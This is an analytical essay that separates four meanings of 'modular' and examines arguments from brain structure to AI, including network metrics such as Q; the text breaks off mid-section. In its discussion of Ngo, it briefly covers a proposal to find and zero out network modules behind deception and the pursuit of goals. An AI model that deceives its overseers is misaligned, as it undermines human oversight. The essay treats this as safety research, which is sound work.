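# Four meanings of "modular" in arguments from brains to AI

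## What are the four things that "modular" can mean?

A modular system consists of distinct parts that keep some independence from one another. Engineers build such systems on purpose. For example, a mechanic can change a car's battery without touching the gearbox. People have long asked whether brains are also built this way. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall assigned mental faculties to separate organs of the brain, and in 1861 Paul Broca tied the articulation of speech to a patch of cortex now called Broca's area. The word "module" became common in psychology after the philosopher Jerry Fodor published a book on the subject in 1983. Network scientists, who study systems such as power grids and friendships as points joined by lines, use the word for clusters of points.

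In arguments from brains to AI, "modular" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the units within each part lie close together, that they are densely wired to one another, that each part can fail without the others failing, or that each part works only from its own information. A brain or a network can have any one of these properties and lack the other three. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs that consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them, so nobody designs their parts. If a network nevertheless divides into parts that researchers can study, remove or replace one at a time, it is much easier to check and repair. People who expect networks to divide this way often cite the brain as a precedent.

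### What it takes for a system to come apart

These arguments concern decomposability, which means that a person can understand or alter a system part by part, with little need to consider the other parts. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a precise version of the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by comparing the interactions within subsystems with the interactions between them. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat the molecules as independent. Simon called such a system decomposable. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

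His example is a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

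The mathematics behind this is a table of rates, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large if the two cubicles share a partition inside one room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and every rate outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. In any system with a table of this form, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building over a long time.

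So near-decomposability comes in degrees, since someone has to decide how small ε must be. It also depends on how long one watches. The rooms would seem independent over an afternoon but not over a week. Simon also had to loosen the definition to allow exceptions. He noted that most industries in an economy interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly everything.

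Simon also observed that scientists usually describe physical and biological systems by where their parts are, and social systems by who interacts with whom. The two descriptions mostly match, because in most physical and biological systems the parts that interact strongly are close together. Nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions, because they allow strong and very specific interactions at a great distance. The more a system relies on such channels, the less we can infer about its structure from its layout.

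### The four senses, in one office

An imaginary publishing company fills a tall building and sells a dozen products, including a road atlas made by six people. All six sit on the third floor. Most of their emails go to each other. When all six are off sick, work on the atlas stops, but the other products still go out on time. Their computer accounts can open only the atlas files. These are four separate facts about the team, and each has a counterpart in the brain.

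The shared floor corresponds to *anatomical modularity*, in which the parts that belong together sit together in a distinct region. The evidence for it is a map of tissue, such as the one the neurologist Korbinian Brodmann made early in the twentieth century. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into numbered areas according to the kinds of cells he saw under the microscope and how they were layered. Such a map shows where one kind of tissue ends and another begins, but not what the tissue does, although many of Brodmann's successors expected each structural "organ" to have its own role. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a recent study of artificial networks, notes that nobody has conclusively established the link between structure and function, and that Brodmann himself was cautious about it. He thought that only very elementary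 functions could have an area entirely to themselves, and that complex ones arose from many areas interacting.

In the office, one would find the second property in the email log rather than the floor plan. *Connectivity modularity* means that the units form groups with many connections within them and few between them. Neuroscientists look for it by treating the brain as a network, with regions as nodes and the connections between them as edges. *A Tri-network Model of Human Semantic Processing* describes measuring the edges either with a scan that traces the bundles of nerve fibres between regions or by correlating the activity of two regions while a person lies at rest. An algorithm then searches for the grouping that best separates dense connections from sparse ones. The quality of the grouping is measured by a score called Q, which is the share of connections inside groups minus the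 share expected by chance. Such groups are easy to find. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* reports groups within groups, four levels deep in both the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and a computer chip, and two or three levels deep in the human brain, depending on the type of scan.

Neuroscientists call the correlation between two regions' activity "functional connectivity", and *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* found clear modules in this kind of data. The term is confusing because "functional" here means only that the two regions' activity rises and falls together. The regions may be doing the same job, or different jobs that happen at the same time, or a third region may be driving both.

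The third property is *functional modularity*, or functional dissociability, which means that damage or change to one process has little effect on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives examples from people with brain injuries who were otherwise cognitively normal: prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognize faces; akinetopsia, the loss of the ability to see motion; and agrammatism, the loss of complex syntax. The evidence in such cases is that a patient with a lesion fails tests of one ability and passes tests of the others. Neuropsychologists put most trust in a double dissociation, where one patient loses ability A and keeps B while another loses B and keeps A, since a single patient might have lost A only because A is harder. A process could meet this definition even if its machinery were spread across the brain, as long as something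 could disable it alone.

A component with *informational encapsulation* can use only its inputs and its own stored information while it is working. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, pictured a special-purpose computer with a private database and no access to at least some of the information available to the rest of the mind. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. It still looks longer to a person who has measured the lines and knows they are equal, so the visual process that judges length apparently cannot use that knowledge. Tests of encapsulation all give people a piece of information and check whether the process in question uses it.

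The word "inputs" in that definition must be read narrowly. If a member of the atlas team could phone any colleague for a fact in the middle of a job, and the answer counted as an input, then every team in the building would be encapsulated, and the property would not distinguish one team from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem by excluding from a system's input any information the system draws on while working.

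A fifth term, *specialization*, is often used alongside these four but describes something weaker. It is the degree to which a unit or group contributes to one task more than to others. A designer who spends seventy per cent of her week on the atlas is specialized in it, but she may sit far from the other atlas staff and write mostly to people outside that group. The dictionary might also fail without her, and she may have access to its files.

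### Each property without the others

The atlas team has all four properties, but other groups in the same building have only some of them, so the properties need not occur together.

The company assigned desks on the fifth floor by lottery, so the people there share only a floor. Each of them writes to colleagues all over the building, works on every product, and has access to every file. A flu outbreak on the fifth floor slows down the whole company.

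The typesetters work from home in six different towns. They email one another all day about fonts and page breaks but rarely email anyone else, so they form the tightest cluster in the email log. But they handle every book. They receive the manuscript in one message and send out the finished pages in another, and without those two messages the company would have no products to sell. They can also open any file they like. Counting their connections to the rest of the company would show that there are few, but not that everything depends on them.

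A third group, which makes the company's wall calendar, is modular only in the functional sense. If all its members resigned, the company would have no calendar, but no other product would suffer. The group is not modular in the other senses because its members sit on six floors, write far more often to printers, photographers and lawyers than to each other, and browse the whole archive for pictures.

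The last group is the proofreaders. They are also scattered through the building, and they rarely write to each other because their work comes from every department and goes straight back. Every product needs them, so the company would come to a halt without them. But the group is encapsulated, because a proofreader at work can see only the page in front of her and the house style guide. She cannot look up what the author meant or what the previous chapter said, even when someone two desks away knows.

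The office example shows that an argument from one of the four properties to another needs an extra premise, a *bridging assumption*. "People who mostly email each other work on the same product" is a bridging assumption, and finding out whether it is true of a given company requires examining that company. The example doesn't prove that brains resemble the fifth floor or the typesetters. In real systems the four properties may well occur together more often than chance would predict, and there are reasons to expect some of them to. *Behavioral Studies Using Large-Scale Brain Networks* notes that brain regions close to one another are likely to belong to the same network module, but also that a module with a psychological meaning, such as the network for working memory, usually spreads over several anatomical modules.

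### Fodor's nine features

Much of the habit of treating the properties as a set goes back to the book that made the word popular. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, declined to define "modular" strictly. He said that a system is modular "to some interesting extent", and he characterized modules by features that they tend to have. There are nine:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or sentences.
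2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus appears. A speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person is aware of the result, and not of the steps that led to it.
4. Fast processing: the work takes about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation.
6. Shallow outputs: the results are cheap to compute and fairly general, on the level of "dog" and not of "proton".
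7. Fixed neural architecture: particular circuitry does the work.
8. Characteristic and specific breakdown patterns: damage produces recognizable disorders.
9. Characteristic pace and order of development: the system matures on much the same schedule in every child.

A module has most of these features to an appreciable degree, but some matter more than others. In the 1983 book Fodor called encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, and two years later he called it essential. One reason is that it helps to explain several of the other features. A process that has no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to, which makes it mandatory. Having less information to search also makes it fast and limits it to results that take little computing.

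Fodor had another reason, which leads back to decomposability. He thought science makes progress where it can isolate simple subsystems that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints the passage). Encapsulated systems meet that condition because nothing elsewhere in the mind affects how they work. A psychologist can study how people perceive length without first having a theory of belief. Thinking and deciding what to believe do not meet the condition, because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on a belief (botany may one day constrain astronomy). Fodor therefore concluded that these central processes are not modular, and he expected little progress in understanding them. Citing him for the view that minds divide into modules is incomplete without adding that he excepted the parts that do the reasoning.

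Fodor's list mixes several of the four senses. Fixed neural architecture concerns tissue, specific breakdown patterns concern what can fail alone, and encapsulation concerns information. No item mentions the density of connections. It would be unfair to call Fodor confused, because he asked why the features tend to occur together and so treated this as a discovery about minds that needs explaining. Later readers make an error when they find one feature in a system and assume it has the rest.

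Even "hardwired", the item that sounds most like anatomy, is looser than it looks. Fodor used it to mean associated with specific, localized and elaborately structured neural systems, but in 1985 he wrote of specific neural mechanisms and only "sometimes even" of specific places. Philosophers now speak of *strong localization*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a system as strongly localized if its circuitry is limited in extent and serves that system alone, and the circuitry need not lie in adjacent areas. The makers of the wall calendar, who work on six different floors, would pass that test as long as they made nothing but calendars, while the fifth floor would fail it. "Localized" in this literature is thus partly a claim about exclusive use, and a reader who takes it to mean "in one spot" will misread the evidence on both sides.

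*Allocating structure to function*, a paper on how brains assign tasks to tissue, explains how easily one can go from a claim about the mind to a claim about the brain. Fodor's modules are components of the mind. It is reasonable to expect the neural structures behind them to be domain specific and encapsulated too, but only if each module has neural structures of its own.

### One word in two fields

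In 2007 the philosopher Vincent Bergeron separated two assumptions that cognitive scientists tend to make together. The functional modularity assumption is that the mind contains separable functional components. The anatomical modularity assumption adds that each component has its own location in the brain. A scan showing that the machinery for some ability is spread across both hemispheres therefore counts against the anatomical assumption but not the functional one. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate. A Network Perspective* likewise allows that a module identified by its function may correspond to a distributed circuit that matches no single anatomical structure.

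Bergeron's anatomical assumption is also stronger than anatomical modularity as defined above. Brodmann's map would show that the cortex has distinct regions even if no region had a job of its own. Bergeron's assumption also requires separable jobs and a match between those jobs and the regions.

Network science has widened the gap between the meanings. The philosopher John Zerilli has warned that psychologists and network scientists use the word "module" for different things. Psychologists in Fodor's tradition mean a mechanism that processes a certain kind of information in a certain way, while network scientists mean a community of nodes, which is any set of points with more lines inside it than leading out. Researchers also partly decide what counts as a node, and may use an anatomical region for one purpose and some other unit for the next.

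The warning matters most when a brain is modular in one of the two senses but not the other. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has argued for *neural reuse*, the view that the brain uses the same regions for many different tasks. Broca's area, once thought to serve speech alone, also plays a part in recognizing other people's actions and in imagining movements. Reuse counts heavily against strong localization, which requires circuitry that serves only one system. But it is compatible with connectivity modularity, since a region can belong to a dense cluster however many tasks the cluster takes part in. Stanley and De Brigard (2016) made this case in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, a reply to Anderson. They wrote that reuse only allegedly conflicts with modularity, because the algorithms of network science can pick out cooperating subsystems in a way that is consistent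 with reuse. One neuroscientist may therefore say that the brain is modular and another that it is not, and both may be right about the same scan because they mean different things by "modular".

Some would settle the matter by adopting the network definition, which lets a network scientist compute an answer, but to a different question. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate. A Network Perspective* objects, with some justification, that Fodor never specified how closed to outside information a mechanism must be to count as encapsulated. It adds that his successors, many of whom dropped encapsulation and call any functionally specialized mechanism a module, never specified how many functions a module can have. However, the algorithm that finds a dense cluster takes connections as its data, and those data do not record which information the cluster can use or what would stop working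 without it.

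## How do arguments from brains to AI change the meaning along the way?

Writers on AI often define modularity by connections and then draw conclusions about what people could understand or remove. *Modularity*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post, defines the term as the extent to which a system divides into clusters. It then claims that we have a better chance of understanding a more modular system's thinking in terms of high-level abstractions. That would follow if each cluster did one job that a person would recognize. But a country's telephone network also divides into clusters, roughly one per town, and you can't learn what people are talking about from a list of the towns.

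Two of the posts that LessWrong lists there, and two academic papers, argue from brains to AI at greater length. They are more careful and often state the bridging assumption, though not always at the step that depends on it.

### From mapped skills to removable parts

In October 2021 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published *Emergent modularity and safety*, which begins by claiming that brains and artificial networks have enough in common that knowledge about one is often a good starting point for reasoning about the other. His first version made a stronger claim, that we should by default expect to understand large networks in roughly the way we understand brains, except where we have specific reasons to think otherwise. Commenters objected that networks might resemble brains more than they resemble other learning programs and still require a third kind of understanding. One pointed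 out that the sentence would hold equally well for houses, because the "except" clause allows so many exceptions. Ngo compared his approach to forecasting, where one starts from a base rate and then adjusts. He still believed the stronger claim, but he rewrote the opening in the weaker form.

Either form only tells us to expect in networks whatever brains have, and leaves open which of the four properties that is. The rest of the argument runs as follows, with the sense of "modular" in brackets:

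1. Neuroscientists have mapped skills such as language use and memory consolidation to specific regions of the brain (specialization, together with anatomical modularity).
2. If a trained network contains modules, they will probably show up in the pattern of its connections (connectivity modularity).
3. Those modules may correspond to particular functions (specialization).
4. If they do, researchers could find the modules behind traits they do not want, such as deception, and set the weights in them to zero (functional modularity).

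Ngo states the assumption that connects the first two steps. A module's neurons could in theory be scattered across the whole network with only tenuous links, but he expects that in practice their connections will reveal them, "similar to how it's done for biological neurons". That comparison is loose. Broca found his area by examining a patient who had lost his speech, and later researchers observed which regions became active during a task. Nobody located language by looking for a dense cluster of nerve fibres. This history supports the claim that skills have regions, but the claim that we could have found those regions from the wiring needs separate evidence.

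One commenter gave a reason to doubt that skill, place and wiring go together in AI. In a brain, signals reach a nearby neuron faster and with less energy than a distant one, so neurons that work together benefit from being close and keeping their connections local. Standard artificial networks have no such penalty for distance, and many of their layers connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. They may therefore lack whatever keeps skill, place and wiring together in the brain.

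Ngo says explicitly that the third step is an open question. He defines emergent modularity by two conditions, that the weights produce a modular structure and that the modules match functions, and he calls the evidence for the second mixed. He cites as support small circuits in artificial networks that do things people can understand, and the effects of brain lesions in humans and other animals. The evidence against it is that some artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. The supporting evidence is also indirect. Circuits show that parts of a network can have a recognizable function, and lesions show that one ability can be lost while others remain, but neither shows that the parts involved are the ones a clustering algorithm would pick out.

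The last step requires more than a match between modules and functions. Zeroing a module removes deception only if no other part of the network can take over the deceiving, and it does so without much other harm only if little else depends on that module. A module's specialization doesn't guarantee either condition. If the publisher fired the designer who spends seventy per cent of her week on the atlas, the atlas might still be published, and the other thirty per cent of her work would suffer. Ngo concedes that removing large chunks of a network would harm abilities we want, and hopes that further training could restore them without bringing back the unwanted ones.

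The modules' functions also change without comment. The argument starts with brain regions that handle language, memory and emotion, and ends with modules that handle deception or the pursuit of goals. To deceive someone, a system has to work out what that person believes and what they would believe after hearing a given sentence, and almost anything the system knows could be relevant. This is close to Fodor's description of the central processes, which he thought were not modular. A language area is therefore a weak precedent for a deception area. This does not refute Ngo, who rightly says that his modules need not be informationally encapsulated, since one can remove a part even if it draws on everything the system knows.

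It would be unfair to accuse Ngo of trading on an ambiguity, because he makes the conclusion conditional and ends by saying that we should be very uncertain whether advanced AIs will have modules that match the skills we care about. He could have argued more simply that people lose single abilities through injury, so networks might too. That argument doesn't involve connections, but it also gives researchers no way to decide where to cut. Connections are part of Ngo's argument because researchers can measure them.

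### From organs to wiring

In April 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research, published *Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity* on the forum under Callum McDougall's name. The team wanted to prove when a process such as evolution or training will produce modular systems. They were puzzled that living things are highly modular, while neural networks produced by genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by mutating and selecting candidates, mostly are not.

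Humans have separate organs, such as the heart and liver. Their brains also have distinct sections that seem to do different things. The cells and other building blocks of each part connect more with one another than with those of other parts.

A heart is a separate, replaceable organ with its own job, so it is anatomically modular and specialized. But it cannot fail alone, because the liver dies soon after the heart stops. The sentence about the brain concerns specialization, and the one after it concerns connectivity. The paper presents all three points as one observation. It then makes the same step in reverse, from connectivity to specialization, describing the evolved networks first as uniformly interconnected messes and then as a blob that does everything at once. Both steps need the unstated premise that parts with different jobs are densely connected inside and sparsely connected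 to each other, and that without such clusters there is no division of labour.

To measure modularity they use Q, the score for connectivity modularity. In its standard form,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_vw − k_v k_w / 2m] δ(c_v, c_w).

Here *m* is the number of connections in the network, and the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. A_vw is 1 if nodes *v* and *w* are connected and 0 otherwise, and k_v is the number of connections *v* has. The fraction k_v k_w / 2m is the number of connections expected between the two nodes by chance. The final term is 1 for nodes in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a group count.

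In a network of two triangles joined by a single connection, six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.86. Chance would put half of them there, so Q is about 0.36. Q would be the same if the connection between the triangles carried a signal that every other node depended on.

The team saw that Q did not quite measure what they wanted. Applying it requires turning a neural network into a diagram of nodes and weighted lines, and they found several ways to do this, with no deep reason to prefer one. Connections can also cancel each other out. If a unit sends its signal to two others, and a further unit subtracts one result from the other, nothing gets through, but Q still counts every line. They hoped for a measure based on information, and the obvious candidate was mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. But it can be high between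 two parts that never communicate, because each retains enough to reconstruct the same input.

Their theory, meanwhile, relies on functional modularity, a different property, in which one part changes and the others stay the same. They call a change of goal modular if one network does well at the old goal, another does well at the new one, and the two are identical except in a single submodule. They also say the change should count as more modular the more "encapsulated" the altered part is from the rest. Fodor used that word to describe which information a process can use, but here it seems to mean only that the part is fairly separate.

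The conclusion depends on functional modularity too. The team ultimately wants to modify and control an agent's goals. People seem to keep their goals separate from their picture of the world when they reason abstractly, and the team asks whether goals inside artificial agents are often submodules as well. If not, perhaps the right training could make them so. An engineer who relied on this would have to be able to change the goal without changing the rest of the agent. If the theory worked, it would provide this directly, because a network that needs to change only one part should adapt fastest when its environment keeps changing one subtask at a time. However, the team failed to reproduce the best-known experiment on this. It is also a separate question whether such a network would have a high Q.

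### Are specialization and modularity the same thing?

The team posted a companion piece, *Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature*, on the same day, and a reader asked in the comments where the division of labour fits in. The reader argued that a hundred thousand cells that pump blood and another hundred thousand that digest food will do better than two hundred thousand cells that each do both, as in Adam Smith's pin factory. They considered organs an example of specialization and suspected the team of merging two ideas: "Specialization is about function, modularity is about connectivity, it seems to me."

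The reader allowed that organs are also modular, but only for reasons of logistics. Digestive cells sit together because food has to reach them, and muscle cells line up so that their forces add. If a body could teleport materials and signals, its heart cells and digestive cells might be scattered at random, and its lungs would have a direct link to every cell. Each cell would be as specialized as before, but a diagram of the connections would no longer look very modular. An artificial network has something like teleportation, because a fully connected layer links every unit to every unit in the next layer without any penalty for the connections. It can still have specialized units, such as the curve detectors that researchers have found in networks that process images.

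Lucius Bushnaq replied for the team that specialization and modularity were "intimately connected, though not synonymous". A cell is a blood-pumping cell because of how its atoms connect. The local nature of physics can't be the only reason for modularity, because designs on computers are sometimes modular too. The reader then split the question in two, asking why each cell doesn't do both jobs and why the cells for the two jobs don't intermingle. The reader thought that specialization answered the first question and locality the second. Bushnaq wanted to explain both and suspected that one set of theorems would do it.

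The reader and Bushnaq then argued about whether specialization is needed at all. The reader said that a cell that makes stomach acid has to keep its potassium steady, while a nerve cell has to let it drop and climb again, so a cell that did both would do at least one badly. Bushnaq replied that some other design might send signals without potassium. Many early neural networks had mixed everything together and scored better than designs with a separate part for each subtask.

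The reader was right about the concepts. The remark about atoms changes the level of description from connections between cells, which determine clustering, to connections inside a cell, which explain what that cell does. The teleporting body shows that cells can keep the same functions while the clusters disappear. Modular designs on computers don't settle the matter either, because the scores that Bushnaq mentioned were Q scores, which describe wiring, for convolutional networks, a type built for images. Each unit in these networks reads only a small patch of the image, so their designers have already built in some locality.

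Bushnaq's conclusion could still be right. If the same conditions reliably produce both clusters and specialized parts, then finding clusters is good evidence of specialization. A theorem showing that they do would supply the assumption missing from the argument, but nobody had one. Bushnaq and the reader were also not always discussing the same thing. At one point Bushnaq asked whether anyone had tried to calculate Q for the brain. The reader did not know, and had assumed that the team meant gross anatomy, such as the separate locations of the cerebellum and the cortex. Bushnaq had been thinking of that as well.

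### From patients to architectures

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, start from two brain disorders. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, but they can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of pumpkins, even when the test uses pictures. The two conditions amount to a double dissociation between language and knowledge of the world.

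Brain scans add evidence of specialization. A set of interconnected areas, usually on the left side of the brain, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or work out what a computer program does.

The researchers divided linguistic ability along the same line. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. ("Functional" here doesn't refer to whether a part can fail alone.) They judged that large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, had mostly mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. They suggested that models that succeed at real-life language use "will need to be *modular*",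 with a division of labour like the brain's.

Engineers could build a modular system from separate components, such as a language model that translates a question into code and a program that runs it, or they could train a single network under conditions that encourage specialized parts to emerge. These methods produce different kinds of module. The program that runs the code receives only what the language model sends it, so it is encapsulated by design. A part that emerges in training has whichever of the four properties the training happened to produce.

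Mahowald and colleagues hold the conclusion less firmly than "will need to be" suggests. In the abstract, they write that humanlike use of language "could require" specialized mechanisms. Shortly before the recommendation, they speculate that models would "require or benefit from" them. Afterwards they ask whether a system without the brain's modular structure could have both competences, and answer, "In theory, yes". They describe separating the two in the architecture as "perhaps the most fail-safe path" to a model that uses language as people do. That is sensible advice for someone who wants humanlike language, because it copies an arrangement that is known to work. It doesn't imply that existing models already divide in this way, or that anyone could remove the language from one and leave the thought.

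Even as advice, the argument assumes that the brain separates language from thought because separation helps with the task. The cause could instead be specific to brains, such as the resources that long nerve fibres need or the order in which the abilities evolved. The paper offers some indirect support for the assumption. Networks trained on other tasks have developed modular structure without being designed to, which suggests that it may be an optimal solution to many complex problems. Elsewhere the paper simply asserts that language and formal reasoning "work best when they are supported by separate processing mechanisms". The brain scans and patient studies show that the two are separate in people, but showing that separation works best would require a comparison with brains that combine them.

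Mahowald and colleagues also make a small inference from anatomy to function. Neither language models nor the brain's language areas show a clear spatial division between syntax and meaning, and they take this to indicate that the two processes are tightly coupled. But two types of cell can be mixed in the same tissue, and a poison that kills one type may spare the other. Bergeron's distinction applies here too, this time to processes that share a place instead of one process spread over many places.

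### Four citations for one claim

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) makes the broadest argument. It argues that AI systems need far more data and energy than people do, that brains are modular, and that engineers should therefore look to the brain for the modules to build. The paper states the second premise in four words, "brains are also modular", and cites four sources for it: Fodor's 1983 book, Simon's 1962 essay, a 2009 network study by David Meunier and colleagues, and a review by Salatiello of how the brain controls movement.

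Fodor's modules are above all encapsulated, and he confined them to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as relatively low-level systems underlying perception and language. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers argued that the whole mind is modular. They would have been the better citation for that claim, though their looser notion of a module makes it weaker. Simon wrote about near-decomposability in complex systems of all kinds. Meunier's group looked for clusters in a network of brain regions. The review of movement describes specialized parts, such as circuits in the spinal cord that store reusable patterns of muscle activity. These works are all relevant, but they support different claims, so together they do not strongly support any one claim.

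Salatiello defines a system as modular if its subsystems have strong connections inside and weak connections to one another, which is connectivity modularity. The next sentence adds that in a "typical" modular system the modules are also specialized and largely autonomous, meaning that they do not rely on other modules to do their jobs. By the end of the paragraph, the modules also receive only the information relevant to their function, which is close to encapsulation. Only the word "typical" links the first property to the others. Whether modular systems typically have all these properties is an empirical question, and *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* gives a reason to doubt it: modular structure in artificial networks does not in general guarantee specialization. Salatiello later acknowledges that modular networks often fail to specialize when nobody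 knows in advance how the task divides.

The examples do not always fit the definition. Salatiello counts the layers of an ordinary neural network as modules, and calls modularity virtually omnipresent in modern AI partly for that reason. But in a simple layered network, units connect only to units in the layer before or after, not to others in their own layer. By the paper's own definition, such a layer is about as far from being a module as a group of units can be.

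A formal definition comes later, and it is looser. A model *f* is modular if one can write it as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)),

where each *m* is a module that works on the input *x*, and φ combines the results. This describes some useful designs, including "mixture of experts" models, in which a routing function sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. But it excludes nothing. For any layered network, let the modules be the units of the first layer and let φ be all the layers after it.

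The survey of the brain shifts between meanings in the same way. It includes a circuit that is defined by its wiring and repeats across the cortex. This circuit is not specialized for any one sense, because it occurs in visual, auditory and motor areas alike. The survey also includes cortical areas, which are patches of neighbouring cells, and a recent map has 180 of them in each hemisphere. It includes large-scale networks of regions that tend to be active together and may lie far apart, and influential studies have found between 7 and 20 of these. It also includes abilities that psychologists infer from test scores. One list has 16 broad abilities and, above them, a general factor that is thought to affect performance on every cognitive task and is therefore close to the opposite of a module. These counts are hard to compare because they are counts of different things. Salatiello grants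 that there is no consensus on which level best captures the principles of human intelligence. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, had already complained that there was little agreement about the proper empirical methods.

Much of this evidence is unnecessary for Salatiello's proposal that engineers identify the functions the brain handles separately and build a module for each, for example one for reasoning and one for language. The proposal depends on a useful division of labour, and it would still make sense if the brain's clusters, areas and encapsulated systems did not match one another.

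Salatiello treats whether a separate reasoning module would help as an open question. Earlier in the paper, though, Salatiello cites Mahowald and colleagues as evidence that modular approaches are "essential" for improving language models, a much stronger claim than "perhaps the most fail-safe path". Progress since then counts against the stronger claim, at least for modules that engineers build in. Mahowald and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 did well with small numbers and poorly with large ones. Language models now do research-level mathematics, and as Salatiello notes, their reasoning seems to come from training that encourages them to write more before they answer, without a dedicated module. The training may still have separated language from reasoning somewhere inside the network, but someone would have to examine the network to find out.

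### Where each argument starts and ends

All four conclusions depend on what the parts do or on what happens when someone changes them, so dense connections matter to them only as evidence of one or the other.

| Argument | Sense it starts from | Sense its conclusion needs | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Specialization and anatomical modularity: skills have brain regions | Functional modularity: zeroing a module removes one trait and little else | Densely connected groups carry out single functions (stated as a condition), and little else depends on them (partly conceded to be false) |
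| AI Safety Camp | Anatomical modularity and specialization: organs and sections of the brain | Functional modularity: an engineer can change an agent's goals and leave the rest alone | Parts with different jobs are also densely connected inside (unstated) |
| Mahowald and colleagues | Functional modularity and specialization: patients lose language and keep thought, and scans show areas that respond only to language | Specialization: separate mechanisms help a model to use language as people do | The brain separates language from thought because the task rewards it (asserted, with indirect support) |
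| Salatiello | Encapsulation, connectivity modularity and specialization, all cited for one claim | Specialization: engineers gain by building a module for each function that the brain separates | Densely connected groups are typically specialized and autonomous (stated as part of the definition), and people learn efficiently because of this (stated as a common belief) |

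## Do brain regions that sit together also form densely connected groups?

Ngo and the AI Safety Camp team both draw conclusions about how parts are connected from where they lie, so their arguments require parts that lie together to be densely connected to one another. Neuroscientists can test this assumption in brains because they can measure both where a piece of tissue lies and what it connects to. They first have to represent the brain as a graph of nodes and edges, and the answer depends partly on how they build the graph.

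### How a brain becomes a graph

For the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, each neuron can be a node. No scanner can map a living person's brain neuron by neuron. The smallest unit in a human brain scan is a voxel, a small cube of tissue that contains roughly a million neurons, according to Betzel (2020) in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*. Researchers usually merge voxels into larger patches and make each patch a node. *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics* points out that this imposes hard boundaries on physically continuous tissue. Merging voxels also hides every connection inside a patch, so if a whole anatomical area is one node, the graph can show whether neighbouring areas connect to each other, but not whether the cells within an area do.

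Anatomists draw the borders between areas of cortex using four kinds of evidence: function (what the neurons respond to), cell architecture (the types and layers of cells that Brodmann studied), connectivity (where fibres come from and go to) and topography (whether the tissue contains an orderly map, for instance of the visual field). All four give much the same border in the primary visual cortex, but they disagree in the strip of cortex that handles touch and movement. Cell architecture divides that strip lengthwise into long, narrow areas, several of which contain their own map of the body. Correlations in activity divide it crosswise, separating the face from the hand in several of those areas at once. Two researchers could therefore choose different nodes for their networks before either looks for clusters. If a researcher defines the areas by their connections, that choice also determines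 part of the answer to whether neighbouring regions form densely connected groups.

The criteria are not independent, though. In *A blueprint of mammalian cortical connectomes*, Goulas, Majka and colleagues (2019) found that in mice, cats, marmosets and macaques, whether two areas are connected is related to their cell architecture as well as the distance between them.

The edges can represent either structural or functional connectivity. *Structural connectivity* means physical pathways. In animals, researchers inject a tracer that travels along the fibres and see where it goes. In living people, they use diffusion MRI to measure the direction in which water moves through the tissue, and a program uses this to reconstruct the likely paths of the fibre bundles (tractography). *Functional connectivity* means correlated activity. A structural graph is sparse because most pairs of regions have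 no direct pathway, while a functional graph has a correlation for every pair, sometimes a negative one.

The physical pathways constrain the correlations, but the two kinds of graph can contain different groups. The edges of a functional graph also depend on one another. If region A's activity follows B's closely, and B's follows C's, then A and C will usually correlate too. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) warns that the usual way of calculating Q may be inappropriate for functional graphs.

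### What goes into Q

To find groups, researchers most often use an algorithm that tries many ways of dividing the nodes and keeps the one with the highest Q. The formula in the AI Safety Camp's work adds up pairs of nodes. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use an equivalent version that adds up groups and is easier to work out by hand:

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

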